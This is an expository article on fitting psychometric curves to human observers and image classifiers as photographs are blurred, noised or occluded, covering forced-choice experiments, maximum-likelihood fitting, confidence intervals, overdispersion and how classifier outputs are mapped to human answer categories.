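# Psychometric curves of people and image classifiers as images degrade

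## How recognition is measured and fitted as an image degrades

A psychometric curve plots the probability that an observer responds correctly against how strong or how degraded the stimulus is. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) traces the practice of fitting such curves back at least to Gustav Fechner in 1860. In object recognition the stimulus is usually a photograph. The experimenter blurs it, adds noise, lowers its contrast or covers part of it, in steps from an intact picture, where people answer almost perfectly, to one where hardly anyone can find the object and people guess.

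Averaging accuracy over all levels of degradation hides how it changes from one level to the next. For example, as blur increases over five levels, Observer A might name 95, 90, 60, 20 and 10% of objects correctly, and Observer B 70, 62, 55, 48 and 40%. Both average 55%, but A makes few mistakes under light blur and then gets worse quickly, while B makes more mistakes on fairly clear pictures and gets worse gradually. A would therefore be the better choice in light mist, and B in thick fog.

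### Classifiers, ImageNet and the averaged score

The same problem arises when one of the observers is an image classifier, a model trained to assign each image to one of a set of categories. A classifier computes a score for every category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Many of the classifiers that researchers have compared with people were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" typically means trained on the 2012 data of a competition derived from the collection. Those data have 1,000 categories and, by the count in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.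 According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers picked the categories so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, and in 2012 they replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions.

For damaged images there is a well-known companion benchmark, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption to them, among them several kinds of noise and blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression. Each type comes at five preset severity levels. To score a classifier on corruption c, they add up its error rates E over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick:

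CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The main figure, the mean corruption error, is the average of the 15 values. Observers A and B would get the same score because each observer's error rates add up to 225 percentage points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich recognized part of this difficulty. They observe that a classifier with few errors on clean images may deteriorate sharply under corruption, while another with more clean errors deteriorates gradually but still has the worse total. They therefore also report a relative score, which first subtracts the error rate on clean images. The mean corruption error fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network, but on the relative score the ResNet networks looked no more robust than AlexNet and perhaps slightly less so. However, the relative score is still a sum over levels, so it does not depend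 on their order.

The object may also be unrecognisable at some of the five severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C images to evaluate methods for steering a model's internal representations, omits level 5 because the damage often obscures the object.

### The forced-choice experiment

Measuring a curve requires a task that a person and a classifier can both perform. The standard design is the one used in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of image manipulation.

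ImageNet's own categories are unsuitable for people. There are more than a hundred breeds of dog among them, and a person who sees a German shepherd for a fifth of a second will most naturally say "dog". Geirhos and colleagues therefore started from the everyday names in MS COCO, another image collection, and used WordNet to find the ImageNet categories that fall under each name. They kept 16 names that were unambiguous and had enough images: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). (For the networks, they summed the scores of all the ImageNet categories under each name and took the highest sum.)

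Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds. The observer sits in a dark chamber, chin on a rest, 123 cm from the screen, and looks at a small central square for 300 ms. The photograph then appears for 200 ms and covers three degrees of visual angle, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length. A patch of noise, the mask, replaces it for another 200 ms. Finally, 16 category icons appear for 1,500 ms, and the observer clicks on the one that fits best. This is a forced choice with no "don't know" option, so observers who are unsure have to guess. If they click more than once, the last click counts. A trial without a click counts as an error, which happened in 1.91% of trials on average.

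The brief exposure and the mask are meant to make the comparison fairer. The three networks process an image once, in one direction, whereas the brain has many feedback connections that could keep processing an image for as long as it is in view. The mask has a 1/f spectrum, meaning that its coarse structure is stronger than its fine structure, much as in natural photographs. It is meant to keep the influence of feedback as small as psychophysical methods allow. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has critics.

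Most manipulations had seven or eight levels. For the noise experiment, the researchers converted each photograph to grey, reduced its contrast to 30% and added a random value between −w and w to each pixel, with w ranging from 0 to 0.9. For blur, they applied a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of up to 40 pixels to images 224 pixels wide. A few manipulations are unsuited to a curve, such as colour versus greyscale, which has only two levels.

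In an eight-level experiment, each observer practiced for about ten minutes, then completed 1,280 trials in random order and saw no photograph twice. Each level had 160 trials, ten per category. If an observer's true success rate at some level is 50%, the rate measured over 160 trials will fall within about four percentage points of it two times out of three. Most experiments had five or six observers, and the twelve experiments together produced 82,880 trials.

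### The formula and its four parameters

The outcome for one observer is a handful of proportions correct, one per level. To turn these into a threshold and a slope, researchers fit a smooth function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in the first part of *The psychometric function*, give the usual form:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the stimulus level and ψ(x) is the probability of a correct response. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Its parameter α sets where on the x-axis it rises, and β sets how steeply. The guess rate γ is the share of responses that are correct when the stimulus carries no information, and the lapse rate λ is the share that are wrong however clear the stimulus is. Therefore ψ ranges from γ to 1 − λ. The formula applies when a larger x means a better image. If x measures blur instead, the curve falls as x increases, and 1 − F replaces F.

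Wichmann and Hill assume that F describes the perceptual mechanism of interest and treat guessing and lapsing as nuisances. The guessing and lapse rates still need correct values, because ignoring lapses can bias both the fitted threshold and slope.

In a forced choice, experimenters usually set γ to one divided by the number of options, which is 0.0625 for 16 categories. If every category has the same number of images, this value holds even when the observer does not spread guesses evenly. An observer who always answers "bottle", for example, is right on exactly 6.25% of trials. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the network ResNet-152 came close to doing this under strong noise. Treutwein and Strasburger prefer to estimate γ from the data when observers favour some answers and there is a reason not to average over the alternatives.

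Suppose that the lapse rate is 0.02. The curve then levels off at 98% correct, and at the midpoint of F, where F = 0.5, performance is

ψ = 0.0625 + (1 − 0.0625 − 0.02) × 0.5 = 0.0625 + 0.45875 ≈ 0.52

or about 52% correct. In a task with two options and the same lapse rate, the midpoint of F lies at 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.74. A threshold of "74% correct" from a two-choice experiment and one of "52% correct" from a 16-choice experiment may thus refer to the same point on F. Conversely, an experimenter who defines the threshold as 50% correct in the 16-choice task is reading the curve slightly below the midpoint, at F ≈ 0.48. None of these conventions is wrong, but a threshold without its performance level is hard to interpret.

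Wichmann and Hill define the slope as the gradient of F at the threshold. The gradient of the plotted curve ψ there is that value multiplied by 1 − γ − λ, which is 0.92 in the 16-choice example and 0.48 in the two-choice one. The same F therefore looks about half as steep on the two-choice plot as on the 16-choice plot.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

How does one find the values of α, β and λ that suit a set of answers best? The usual method is maximum likelihood. One takes a candidate curve, calculates how probable the observer's actual answers would be if that curve were true, and adjusts the parameters until this probability is as high as it can get. Treutwein and Strasburger build up the calculation from single trials. A correct answer at level x contributes the factor ψ(x), a wrong answer contributes 1 − ψ(x), and the likelihood of the whole session is the product of all these factors.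 Since the product of a thousand numbers below one is vanishingly small, in practice one works with its logarithm. If the observer gave c_i correct answers in n_i trials at level x_i, the binomial log-likelihood is

log L = Σ_i [ log C(n_i, c_i) + c_i log ψ(x_i) + (n_i − c_i) log(1 − ψ(x_i)) ]

The term C(n_i, c_i) is the number of orders in which the correct answers could have occurred among the trials. It is the same for every candidate curve, so it does not affect which curve fits best. The formula assumes that trials are independent and that the chance of success at a given level stays constant through the session.

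*The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, a guide that accompanies the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for such fits, includes a small example. An observer tries to detect a faint pattern in a two-choice task at five contrasts, with 100 trials at each. The fit fixes γ at 0.5 and λ at 0.01 and estimates the other two parameters.

| Contrast | Correct out of 100 | Fitted curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
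| 0.01 | 58 | 58.4 |
| 0.02 | 62 | 64.8 |
| 0.04 | 78 | 74.4 |
| 0.08 | 85 | 85.9 |
| 0.16 | 95 | 95.1 |

At contrast 0.08 the fitted curve contributes 85 log 0.859 + 15 log 0.141 ≈ −42.3 to the total, leaving aside the constant term. A curve that predicted 95% correct at this contrast would contribute −49.3. Because the logarithms are natural, this difference of 7 makes the 85 correct and 15 wrong answers about a thousand times less probable under that curve. The best fit is the curve with the highest sum over all five contrasts, even if another curve does better at one of them. The fitted curve here, for example, runs above the data at 0.02 and below them at 0.04.

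No formula gives the best parameters, so a computer searches for them step by step. Without constraints, the search may return impossible values, such as a negative lapse rate, which would imply that the observer can be right more than 100% of the time. Wichmann and Hill prevent this by restricting the lapse rate λ to between 0 and 0.06, a range based on their experience with trained human observers. Treutwein and Strasburger instead give each parameter a smooth prior distribution, which penalizes implausible values without a sharp cut-off.

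### Confidence intervals and goodness of fit

A fitted threshold is estimated from a limited number of trials, so a meaningful comparison between two observers requires some idea of the uncertainty. Textbook formulas for standard errors assume large samples, and they can be badly off for psychophysical experiments, which typically have between 4 and 10 levels with 20 to 100 trials at each. In the second part of their work, Wichmann and Hill (2001) instead recommend a resampling method called the parametric bootstrap. This method treats the fitted curve as the true one and simulates random answers from it, at the same levels and with the same number of trials as in the real experiment. It then fits a new curve to the simulated answers and records the threshold and slope. After a thousand or more repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of the simulated thresholds serves as the confidence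 interval. Because the original fitted curve is itself only an estimate, Wichmann and Hill repeat the procedure from eight neighbouring parameter settings and report the widest interval.

The interval covers only sampling error. Finding out whether the same person would perform equally well next week requires testing that person again.

In their simulations, Wichmann and Hill also found that including some levels with high performance locates a threshold better than spending most trials close to it, a result they call "somewhat counterintuitive". Proportions near 100% vary less by chance than proportions in the middle of the range, so they constrain the fitted curve more tightly. To estimate the slope with a given precision, designs with some levels above 90% correct needed only about 200 trials, whereas designs without any high-performance level needed close to 960. Even for the threshold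 itself, Wichmann and Hill advise including at least one level at which the observer is right 95% of the time or more. Undistorted photographs will often provide such a level for human observers, although a weak classifier may never reach it.

All of this assumes that the curve describes the data. The usual measure of misfit is the deviance, which is twice the amount by which the log-likelihood of a model that reproduces every observed proportion exactly exceeds that of the fitted curve. It is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the points move away from the curve. For the contrast data above, the deviance is about 1.1, which is small, since chance scatter around a correct curve with five levels would typically produce a value between three and five.

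Many researchers judge whether a deviance is too large by comparing it with a chi-squared distribution. Wichmann and Hill show that this is risky. In one simulated experiment with six levels and 50 trials at each, the chi-squared test missed about 60% of the bad fits. In another, with 240 levels and only two trials at each, it rejected almost 90% of the good fits. They propose simulating the reference distribution instead. In their method, one generates artificial data sets from the fitted curve, calculates the deviance of each, and rejects the fit if the real deviance exceeds 97.5% of the simulated ones.

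A fitted curve can have an acceptable deviance and still be wrong. Wichmann and Hill give an example from a visual masking experiment with ten levels and 50 trials at each. The deviance of the fitted curve was in the middle of the simulated range, but the points tended to lie above the curve where it predicted low performance and below it where it predicted high performance. The correlation between the deviations and the predicted performance was −0.61, and fewer than two in a thousand simulations produced a correlation at least this negative. Wichmann and Hill therefore rejected the fitted function. Plotting the deviations in trial order can similarly reveal learning, which breaks the assumption of a constant success rate.

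### The choice of F

So far F has been any S-shaped function, but a fit requires a particular one. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − α)/β)), is a common choice. Others are the Weibull function, 1 − e^(−(x/α)^β), and the cumulative Gaussian, the running total of a bell curve. Theorists have argued at length about which is right. Treutwein and Strasburger say this is difficult to settle from data, and they use the logistic purely for convenience.

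The three functions can be so alike that no realistic experiment would separate them, but the choice between them can still change the fitted slope and threshold. Wichmann and Hill plotted a Weibull, a logistic, a cumulative Gaussian and a Gumbel curve with parameters chosen so that all four practically coincide. They then generated a small data set from the average of the four curves, with 20 trials at each of six levels, and fitted it once with a Weibull and once with a logistic. The parameters they report imply a modest difference in the midpoint of F, which is at a stimulus level of about 7.5 for the Weibull and 7.8 for the logistic. The slopes at those points differ more, at about 0.16 and 0.25. At F = 0.2, the thresholds are 5.4 and 6.4. If two observers had both given exactly these answers, someone who fitted one with a Weibull and the other with a logistic could have reported a large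 difference in slope between them.

They advise reporting the threshold and slope at the midpoint of F, where the width of the confidence interval hardly depends on the function chosen. At F = 0.2, the choice of function could change the width by a factor of nearly two. It also seems prudent to fit people and models with the same function, and to check whether a difference in slope remains when both are refitted with another.

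Thresholds can also differ only because two functions define them differently. The Palamedes Toolbox guide fits its contrast data with the Weibull function and the related Quick function. The two fitted curves are identical at every contrast and have the same likelihood, but the software reports a threshold of 0.059 for the Weibull and 0.040 for the Quick. This is because α marks the point where F is 63% in the Weibull and 50% in the Quick. The Weibull threshold is about 50% higher, although the observer's performance is the same.

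Sometimes one form of the curve fits the data better than another. In *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, 26 observers compared durations, giving 45 curves. The researchers fitted each curve on both a linear and a logarithmic scale of duration. The logarithmic fit was better for most curves, but the linear fit was better for some, and the two were about equally good for others.

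*Model-free estimation of a psychometric function* describes a method that avoids choosing F and assumes only that the curve is smooth. To estimate the curve at each level x, it fits a straight line to the data around x, on a transformed scale that rules out impossible probabilities, and gives nearby levels more weight than distant ones. The threshold is where the resulting curve crosses the chosen performance level. The experimenter must instead choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. A narrow bandwidth makes the curve follow noise in the data, while a very wide one brings it close to an ordinary parametric fit and any bias that fit may have. Cross-validation and resampling can help to find a value in between, though with only five or six levels there are few nearby points for each local fit. The guess rate and the lapse rate must still be supplied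 as before.

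## What counts as a trial when the observer is a classifier

Maximum likelihood fitting treats every trial as a random draw in which the observer succeeds with probability ψ(x). This is easy to accept for people, because their attention and exact direction of gaze vary from one glimpse to the next. Someone may take the same blurred photograph for a cat one day and a dog another. A standard image classifier, however, performs the same arithmetic whenever it receives the same pixels, so it gives the same answer every time. For a classifier, ψ(x) must therefore describe something other than variation in its answers to a single image.

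In most experiments, the probability of a correct answer refers to the choice of image. Suppose a classifier correctly names 60% of all photographs of some kind at a certain level of blur. An experimenter who picks 100 of these photographs at random will count about 60 correct answers, give or take five, just as if each answer came from the toss of a biased coin. The binomial formula therefore holds even for a deterministic classifier, as long as every trial uses a new image picked at random.

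Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of randomness with a standard identity:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance because a model may give different answers to the same question. Wang focuses mainly on language models, whose answers vary a lot, and says that ordinary classifiers have no interesting prediction noise.

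At some level of blur, a person might recognise half of the images 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while a classifier always recognises one half and never the other. Both are right on 50% of trials, so a curve pooled over images has the same value for both at this level. The variance of a single trial with a random image is also the same for both, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the person, 0.16 of this is data variance and 0.09 is prediction variance, whereas for the classifier all of it is data variance.

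Geirhos and colleagues picked the photographs at random for each participant and never repeated one, so we cannot tell from their human data how consistently a person would answer the same image. To get comparable error bars for the networks, they ran each network on seven different sets of photographs, each as large as one person's session, and plotted the range of accuracies. Seven was the most sets they could make without using a photograph twice.

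### A single blurred image

Blur adds no randomness. The same photograph passed through the same filter always yields the same pixels, so for one image a classifier gives a single right or wrong answer at each level. An invented example:

| Blur (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The classifier's answer is wrong at a blur of 7 pixels and right again at 10. This is possible because extra blur can remove details that suggest a wrong category as well as those that suggest the right one.

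This complicates the threshold for a single image (the image-level threshold). If the answers switch only once, the threshold lies between the levels on either side of the switch, and the curve is a step with no measurable slope. In the example, where the answers switch more than once, the threshold lies between 3 and 7 pixels if one goes by the first failure, and between 10 and 15 if one goes by the last success. An image-level threshold for a classifier therefore needs a stated rule. A smooth curve appears only when one pools many images, and its slope depends partly on how much the images differ in difficulty.

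### Randomness that experimenters can add

With noise, however, an experimenter can add many random patterns to the same photograph, and the share of patterns on which the classifier is right is the probability of a correct answer for that photograph. Covering the object with randomly placed patches works the same way.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fitted psychometric curves to the answers of vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Each image was only a patch of noise, filtered to a particular coarseness and shown at a contrast from 0 to 0.8, and they asked the models whether it contained a pattern. They generated ten new patches for every combination of contrast, coarseness and question wording, then fitted a Weibull function to the share of "yes" answers.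 Their formula has no guess rate, so the fitted curve starts at 0% "yes" at zero contrast even if a model often answers "yes" to a blank image.

The estimated sensitivity also depended heavily on the wording of the question, across the 25 wordings tested. In some models, small changes in phrasing often turned a "yes" into a "no" for the same contrast and coarseness. A human experiment normally keeps the instructions constant, so this variation has no obvious counterpart in the human data.

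Another option is to use random crops, cutting a slightly different square from the photograph on each trial instead of always feeding the network the central one. However, a crop also moves the object and may cut part of it off, which adds a little occlusion to a test of blur. In the earlier experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw photographs 256 pixels wide while the networks received only the central 224 pixels. In the later experiments, they shrank the whole photograph to 224 pixels for both people and networks.

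One can also disturb the network itself with dropout, which switches off a random share of its units, usually only during training. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2018) kept dropout on during testing, randomly switching off half of the units in two late layers of AlexNet, with five random seeds. Most runs produced broadly similar curves, but at single points two runs differed by as much as 16.5 percentage points, and in over half of the conditions the largest gap was more than 10.

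Vision-language models have another source of variation between trials, because they usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model nearly always produces the most probable word, and at higher values less probable words come up more often. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025), three runs gave identical answers at a temperature of 0.1 and varied considerably at 1.0. Raising the temperature does not always add much variation, though. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), vision-language models' estimates of the slant of textured surfaces clustered around a few values and hardly changed with temperature.

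Some of these sources of randomness are more useful than others for comparing models with people. An experimenter can show people the same images and noise patterns that the model received. A dropout rate or a temperature has no known human equivalent, and the experimenter's choice of its value partly determines the slope of the model's curve. It therefore seems best to use randomness from images and noise where possible, and to report any other source separately.

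### When responses vary more or less than the binomial assumes

The binomial formula gives the right variance if each trial has its own randomly picked image. Many experiments do otherwise, for example by using one fixed set of images for every observer or by showing each image several times. The table below gives the standard deviation of the percentage correct over 100 trials for the person and the classifier described above, both right half the time. It ignores the person's memory of repeated images.

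| Images used in each session | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new images, each shown once | 5 | 5 |
| The same 100 images, half of them easy | 3 | 0 |
| 10 new images, each shown ten times | 13 | 16 |

The binomial value is 5 in every case. With a fixed set of images, the responses vary less than this because the number of easy and hard images no longer changes from session to session. A deterministic classifier does not vary at all. With only ten images, the responses vary more, since a lucky pick of easy images raises the score on ten trials at a time. If an experimenter shows m images k times each, and V is the data variance, the variance of the proportion correct is

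[p(1 − p) + (k − 1)V] / (mk)

For the person, p = 0.5 and V = 0.16, which gives a variance of (0.25 + 9 × 0.16)/100 = 0.0169 and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

Variation above the binomial level is called overdispersion. It also occurs when a person's attention drifts or when one answer influences the next. It mainly makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) addresses it with psignifit 4, a free software package for fitting psychometric curves.

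Their method replaces the binomial with a beta-binomial model, which adds a step. Trials at the same level form a block. For each block the model first draws a success probability at random, from a distribution whose average is ψ(x), and then draws the individual answers with that probability. A new parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the success probability strays from the curve. In a block of N trials, the variance of the proportion correct is

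[η² + (1 − η²)/N] ψ(1 − ψ)

which is 1 + (N − 1)η² times the binomial variance. If η is 0, this is the ordinary binomial. If η is 1, more trials in the same block do not reduce the uncertainty at all. With 160 trials at a level and performance at 50%, an η of 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points.

The software estimates η together with the threshold, the width of the curve and the lapse rate. The width is the distance between the levels at which F reaches 0.05 and 0.95, so a wide curve has a shallow slope. For a forced choice, the software fixes the guess rate at its usual value. It combines the data with prior distributions for the parameters and returns an interval for each parameter.

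Schütt and colleagues tested this on simulated observers. When η was 0.2, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true threshold and width in 92 to 97% of cases. When η was 0.5, coverage fell as low as about 80% for the threshold, because the default prior assigns low probability to such strong overdispersion. A purely binomial analysis did worse, especially with many trials. In real data from practised observers in contrast experiments, η never exceeded 0.35. For 85 of those data sets, an earlier version of the software would have rejected the fit for excessive deviance, but psignifit 4 keeps the data and widens the intervals.

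The model cannot represent responses that vary less than the binomial, because η cannot be negative. Responses to a fixed set of images do vary less, so the intervals will be too wide for predicting results on those same images. Schütt and colleagues also recommend about ten blocks or more for estimating η, but most object recognition experiments have only seven or eight levels.

Using the same photographs at every level causes a more serious problem. If the ten photographs in an experiment happen to be easy, the classifier will do too well at every level of blur. The whole curve shifts, but the points still lie close to it, so neither the deviance nor η will look unusual. Schütt and colleagues warn against pooling trials automatically when some natural images make the task much harder than others. One remedy is to resample whole photographs, each with its answers at all levels, refit the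 curve each time and use the spread of the fitted thresholds as the interval.

### From 1,000 scores to 16 answers

The classifier produces 1,000 category scores that add up to one. To count its correct answers, researchers must first convert these scores into one of the 16 answers that people could give. Geirhos and colleagues did this by summing the scores of the categories that belong to each answer and ignoring all other categories.

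*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a later comparison with the same 16 categories, averages the scores within each group instead of adding them up. This matters because the groups, which together contain 227 ImageNet categories, including the many breeds of dog, vary greatly in size. Suppose that 100 ImageNet categories fall under "dog" and two under "elephant", and that a blurred photograph gets a score of 0.004 for each breed of dog and 0.1 for each kind of elephant. Adding the scores makes the answer "dog" (0.4 against 0.2), while averaging them makes it "elephant" (0.1 against 0.004).

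The argument for averaging comes from Bayes' rule. If the 1,000 categories were about equally common in training, a group of n categories was n times as common as a single category, and its summed score reflects this. In the experiment, all 16 groups are equally common. Dividing each sum by the group's frequency in training corrects for the difference. Because that frequency is proportional to n, this is equivalent to averaging.

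An alternative is to retrain the network's last layer to give 16 answers directly. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* rejects this because the choices made in training could bias the comparison. In ShuffleNet, a small network, the last layer contains more than half of the parameters.

The rule also affects how a classifier answers when the image carries no information. A classifier that gave all 1,000 categories the same score would always answer "dog" under the summing rule, while all 16 groups would tie under the averaging rule. So a preference for some answers can come from the mapping as well as from the network.

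### Drift towards a few answers

Geirhos and colleagues measured such preferences with the entropy of the responses. If an observer gives answer k on a share q_k of trials, the entropy is −Σ q_k log₂ q_k. It is 4 bits when the observer uses all 16 answers equally often, 1 bit when it uses only two answers equally often, and 0 when every answer is the same.

People spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories at all levels of degradation. The three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, concentrated their answers on fewer categories as the signal weakened. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost regardless of the object. When the researchers scrambled the phase of the images, which disrupts the position of edges and shapes, the same network favoured "dog" and "bird".

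Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often moved towards a constant. This constant was roughly the best output for a model that could not see the input, which is close to falling back on the most common training categories. For an ImageNet classifier, it would mean similar scores for all 1,000 categories, which does not fit the drift towards "bottle" well. Geirhos and colleagues found that the frequency of categories in training did not fully explain the preferences, which also changed with the kind of degradation. Under strong noise, the networks also became more certain again, putting high scores on a few categories.

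The drift is also not inevitable, since networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on degraded images kept an entropy close to 4 bits on those kinds of degradation, even at levels where their accuracy was low.

A network that answers "bottle" to every image still scores 6.25% across all categories, so the overall guess rate hardly changes. But with ten images per category, it is right on exactly ten of 160 trials every time, whereas a random guesser's score would have a standard deviation of about three. This is another case of responses that vary less than the binomial assumes. Pooled accuracy also appears to settle at the guess rate in vision-language models. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that blur and occlusion reduced open models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions only to the level of guessing, although most of the models predicted a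 larger drop when prompted for a forecast.

For single categories, a fixed guess rate of 6.25% can be badly wrong. A network that answers "bottle" to everything is right on 100% of bottles and 0% of cats. The fitted curve for cats cannot go below 6.25%, so its threshold and slope may shift to compensate. For bottles, accuracy may fall under moderate noise and rise again under strong noise, which no S-shaped function can describe. The problem is hard to notice in a small experiment. With ten cat photographs at one level, a random guesser gets none right 52% of the time, so a score of zero does not show that the network is biased against cats. With 70 photographs, the total across all seven network runs, the chance is about 1%. Anyone who wants curves for single categories should first check how the responses are spread across categories and, if the spread is uneven, estimate a separate guess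 rate for each.

One could try to make the network guess more like a person by drawing its answer at random, with the scores as probabilities, instead of taking the category with the highest score. This would also supply the missing trial-to-trial randomness. A higher temperature flattens the scores and spreads the answers over more categories.

Sampling answers lowers accuracy. If the right category has a score of 0.6 and the others share the remaining 0.4, taking the highest score always gives the right answer, but drawing an answer with the scores as probabilities gives it only 60% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues tested sampling with ResNet-50 on images with moderate noise (w = 0.1). When they raised the temperature until the entropy of the network's answers matched that of people's answers, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people. A curve from sampled answers therefore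 depends on the temperature as well as the network, and its threshold means little unless the temperature is known.

### PsyPhy: 200 levels and no fitted function

RichardWebster and colleagues used the PsyPhy framework, which supplied the dropout results above, to test five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They looked for each network's "preferred view" of each category, the image with the highest score for the correct answer, instead of picking images at random. They searched ImageNet's training photographs and, for 40 computer-modelled objects, 100,000 renderings of each object at random angles and sizes.

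They then degraded each preferred view in 200 steps, with smaller steps near the original. They blurred and occluded the photographs, added salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white), and changed the brightness, contrast and sharpness. For the rendered objects, they also varied rotation and size.

In the many-choice version, the network must pick the correct category out of 1,000. Each category contributes one trial per level, so there are 1,000 trials per level for photographs and 40 for rendered objects. In the two-choice version, the network receives a degraded image, the intact original and an intact image of something else. It has no built-in way to choose between two images, so the researchers compared the activity in its last feature layer. A trial counts as correct if the activity for the degraded image correlates more strongly with the activity for the original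 than with the activity for the other image. The network can therefore get a trial right even if it would misname the object.

RichardWebster and colleagues plotted each point as the average of 15 neighbouring levels instead of fitting a psychometric function. With 200 levels, this gives a readable curve without assuming its shape, but no estimate of slope or lapse rate and no test of fit. Averaging may also hide real behaviour. The same photographs recur at every level of blur, so small reversals in the many-choice curve come from images that the network gets wrong at one level and right at the next, as in the invented example above. Averaging smooths these reversals away.

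The preferred views also affect the curves. By design, each network starts from its best images, most of which it saw in training, so it makes hardly any errors on undegraded images. The curves therefore describe favourable cases, and the networks would probably tolerate less damage on a random sample of photographs.

The networks did poorly on many tests. In the two-choice task, performance was stable only for rotation, contrast and sharpness, and accuracy fell below 80% for the other changes. When a rendered object shrank to 20% of its original size, accuracy was about 60% or less for all five networks, although the object was still clearly visible. In the many-choice task, rotation brought accuracy below about 20% at some angles. Accuracy fell quickly as contrast increased, but lowering the contrast had little effect until it was very low. All five networks showed the same trends, so RichardWebster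 and colleagues suggest that training data matter more than architecture. The summary chart compares kinds of degradation using the area under each curve.

The human data are much sparser. Twenty-four people took part (21 for contrast), and each completed five trials at one fixed level per condition, so each condition gives a single point rather than a curve. Each point averages about 120 trials, so the standard error at 80% correct is roughly four percentage points, before allowing for differences between people. The images appeared for 50 ms and used VGG-16's preferred views, which favoured that network.

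In the many-choice task, people had only three options while the networks had 1,000, so guessing would score 33% for a person and 0.1% for a network. Equal percentages would therefore mean different things, and the human advantage in this task comes partly from having fewer options. The two-choice comparison avoids this problem. Across both tasks, people did better in most conditions, and human and model performance showed some consistency in only two of eleven experiments. The networks did better when contrast decreased and when brightness increased, where people scored about 9% below VGG-19.

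### Simulated participants in a duck–rabbit study

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used psignifit to fit the same function to people and classifiers, but they varied the image's category rather than its degradation. Their images run from duck to rabbit, and the curve shows how often an observer answers "rabbit". There is no right answer in the middle of the range, so the curve doesn't measure how much blur or noise an observer can tolerate. The study is relevant here because it shows a way to treat a classifier as a participant.

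The researchers mixed the numerical representations of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit, and gave the mixtures to an image generator. They also used six settings of guidance, which controls how closely the generator follows the text. They generated ten images for each combination of proportion and guidance, or 300 in total. Twenty people saw each image for half a second and chose between duck and rabbit. The researchers excluded one participant for unrealistic responses.

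For each of eight ImageNet classifiers, the scores of two duck categories and three rabbit categories were averaged separately, and the two averages were rescaled to add up to one. The rescaled rabbit average was the probability of answering "rabbit". One random draw per image produced the answers of one simulated participant, and 19 rounds of draws matched the number of human participants. Each curve is based on 50 answers, ten at each of five levels.

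| | People | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the curve, relative to an equal mixture | −0.006 to −0.031 | −0.036 to −0.138 |
| Slope at the midpoint | 3.9 to 6.8 | 3.2 to 9.2 |

The ranges cover the six guidance settings and, in the second column, all eight classifiers. A negative midpoint means observers began to answer "rabbit" before the mixture was half rabbit. Classifiers leaned towards "rabbit" more than people did, and most had steeper curves, with AlexNet as the main exception. A second experiment with elephants and rabbits gave similar but weaker results.

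All 19 simulated participants for a classifier use the same probabilities, so they differ only because of random sampling, whereas the 19 people may have had different ideas of what a rabbit looks like. Random sampling also tends to flatten a curve. If the researchers had taken the higher of the two scores instead, the classifiers' curves would probably have been even steeper, so the sampling is unlikely to explain why most of them were steeper than people's.

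The exact slopes may not be accurate, because most of them lie above the upper end of their reported 95% intervals, for people as well as classifiers. This is probably due to the small number of trials. Schütt and colleagues report that with fewer than 200 to 300 trials, the default prior can strongly bias some estimates of the curve's width. The fits looked acceptable by deviance, except for AlexNet at the highest guidance setting, but the researchers used a chi-squared cut-off, which is unreliable for small data sets.

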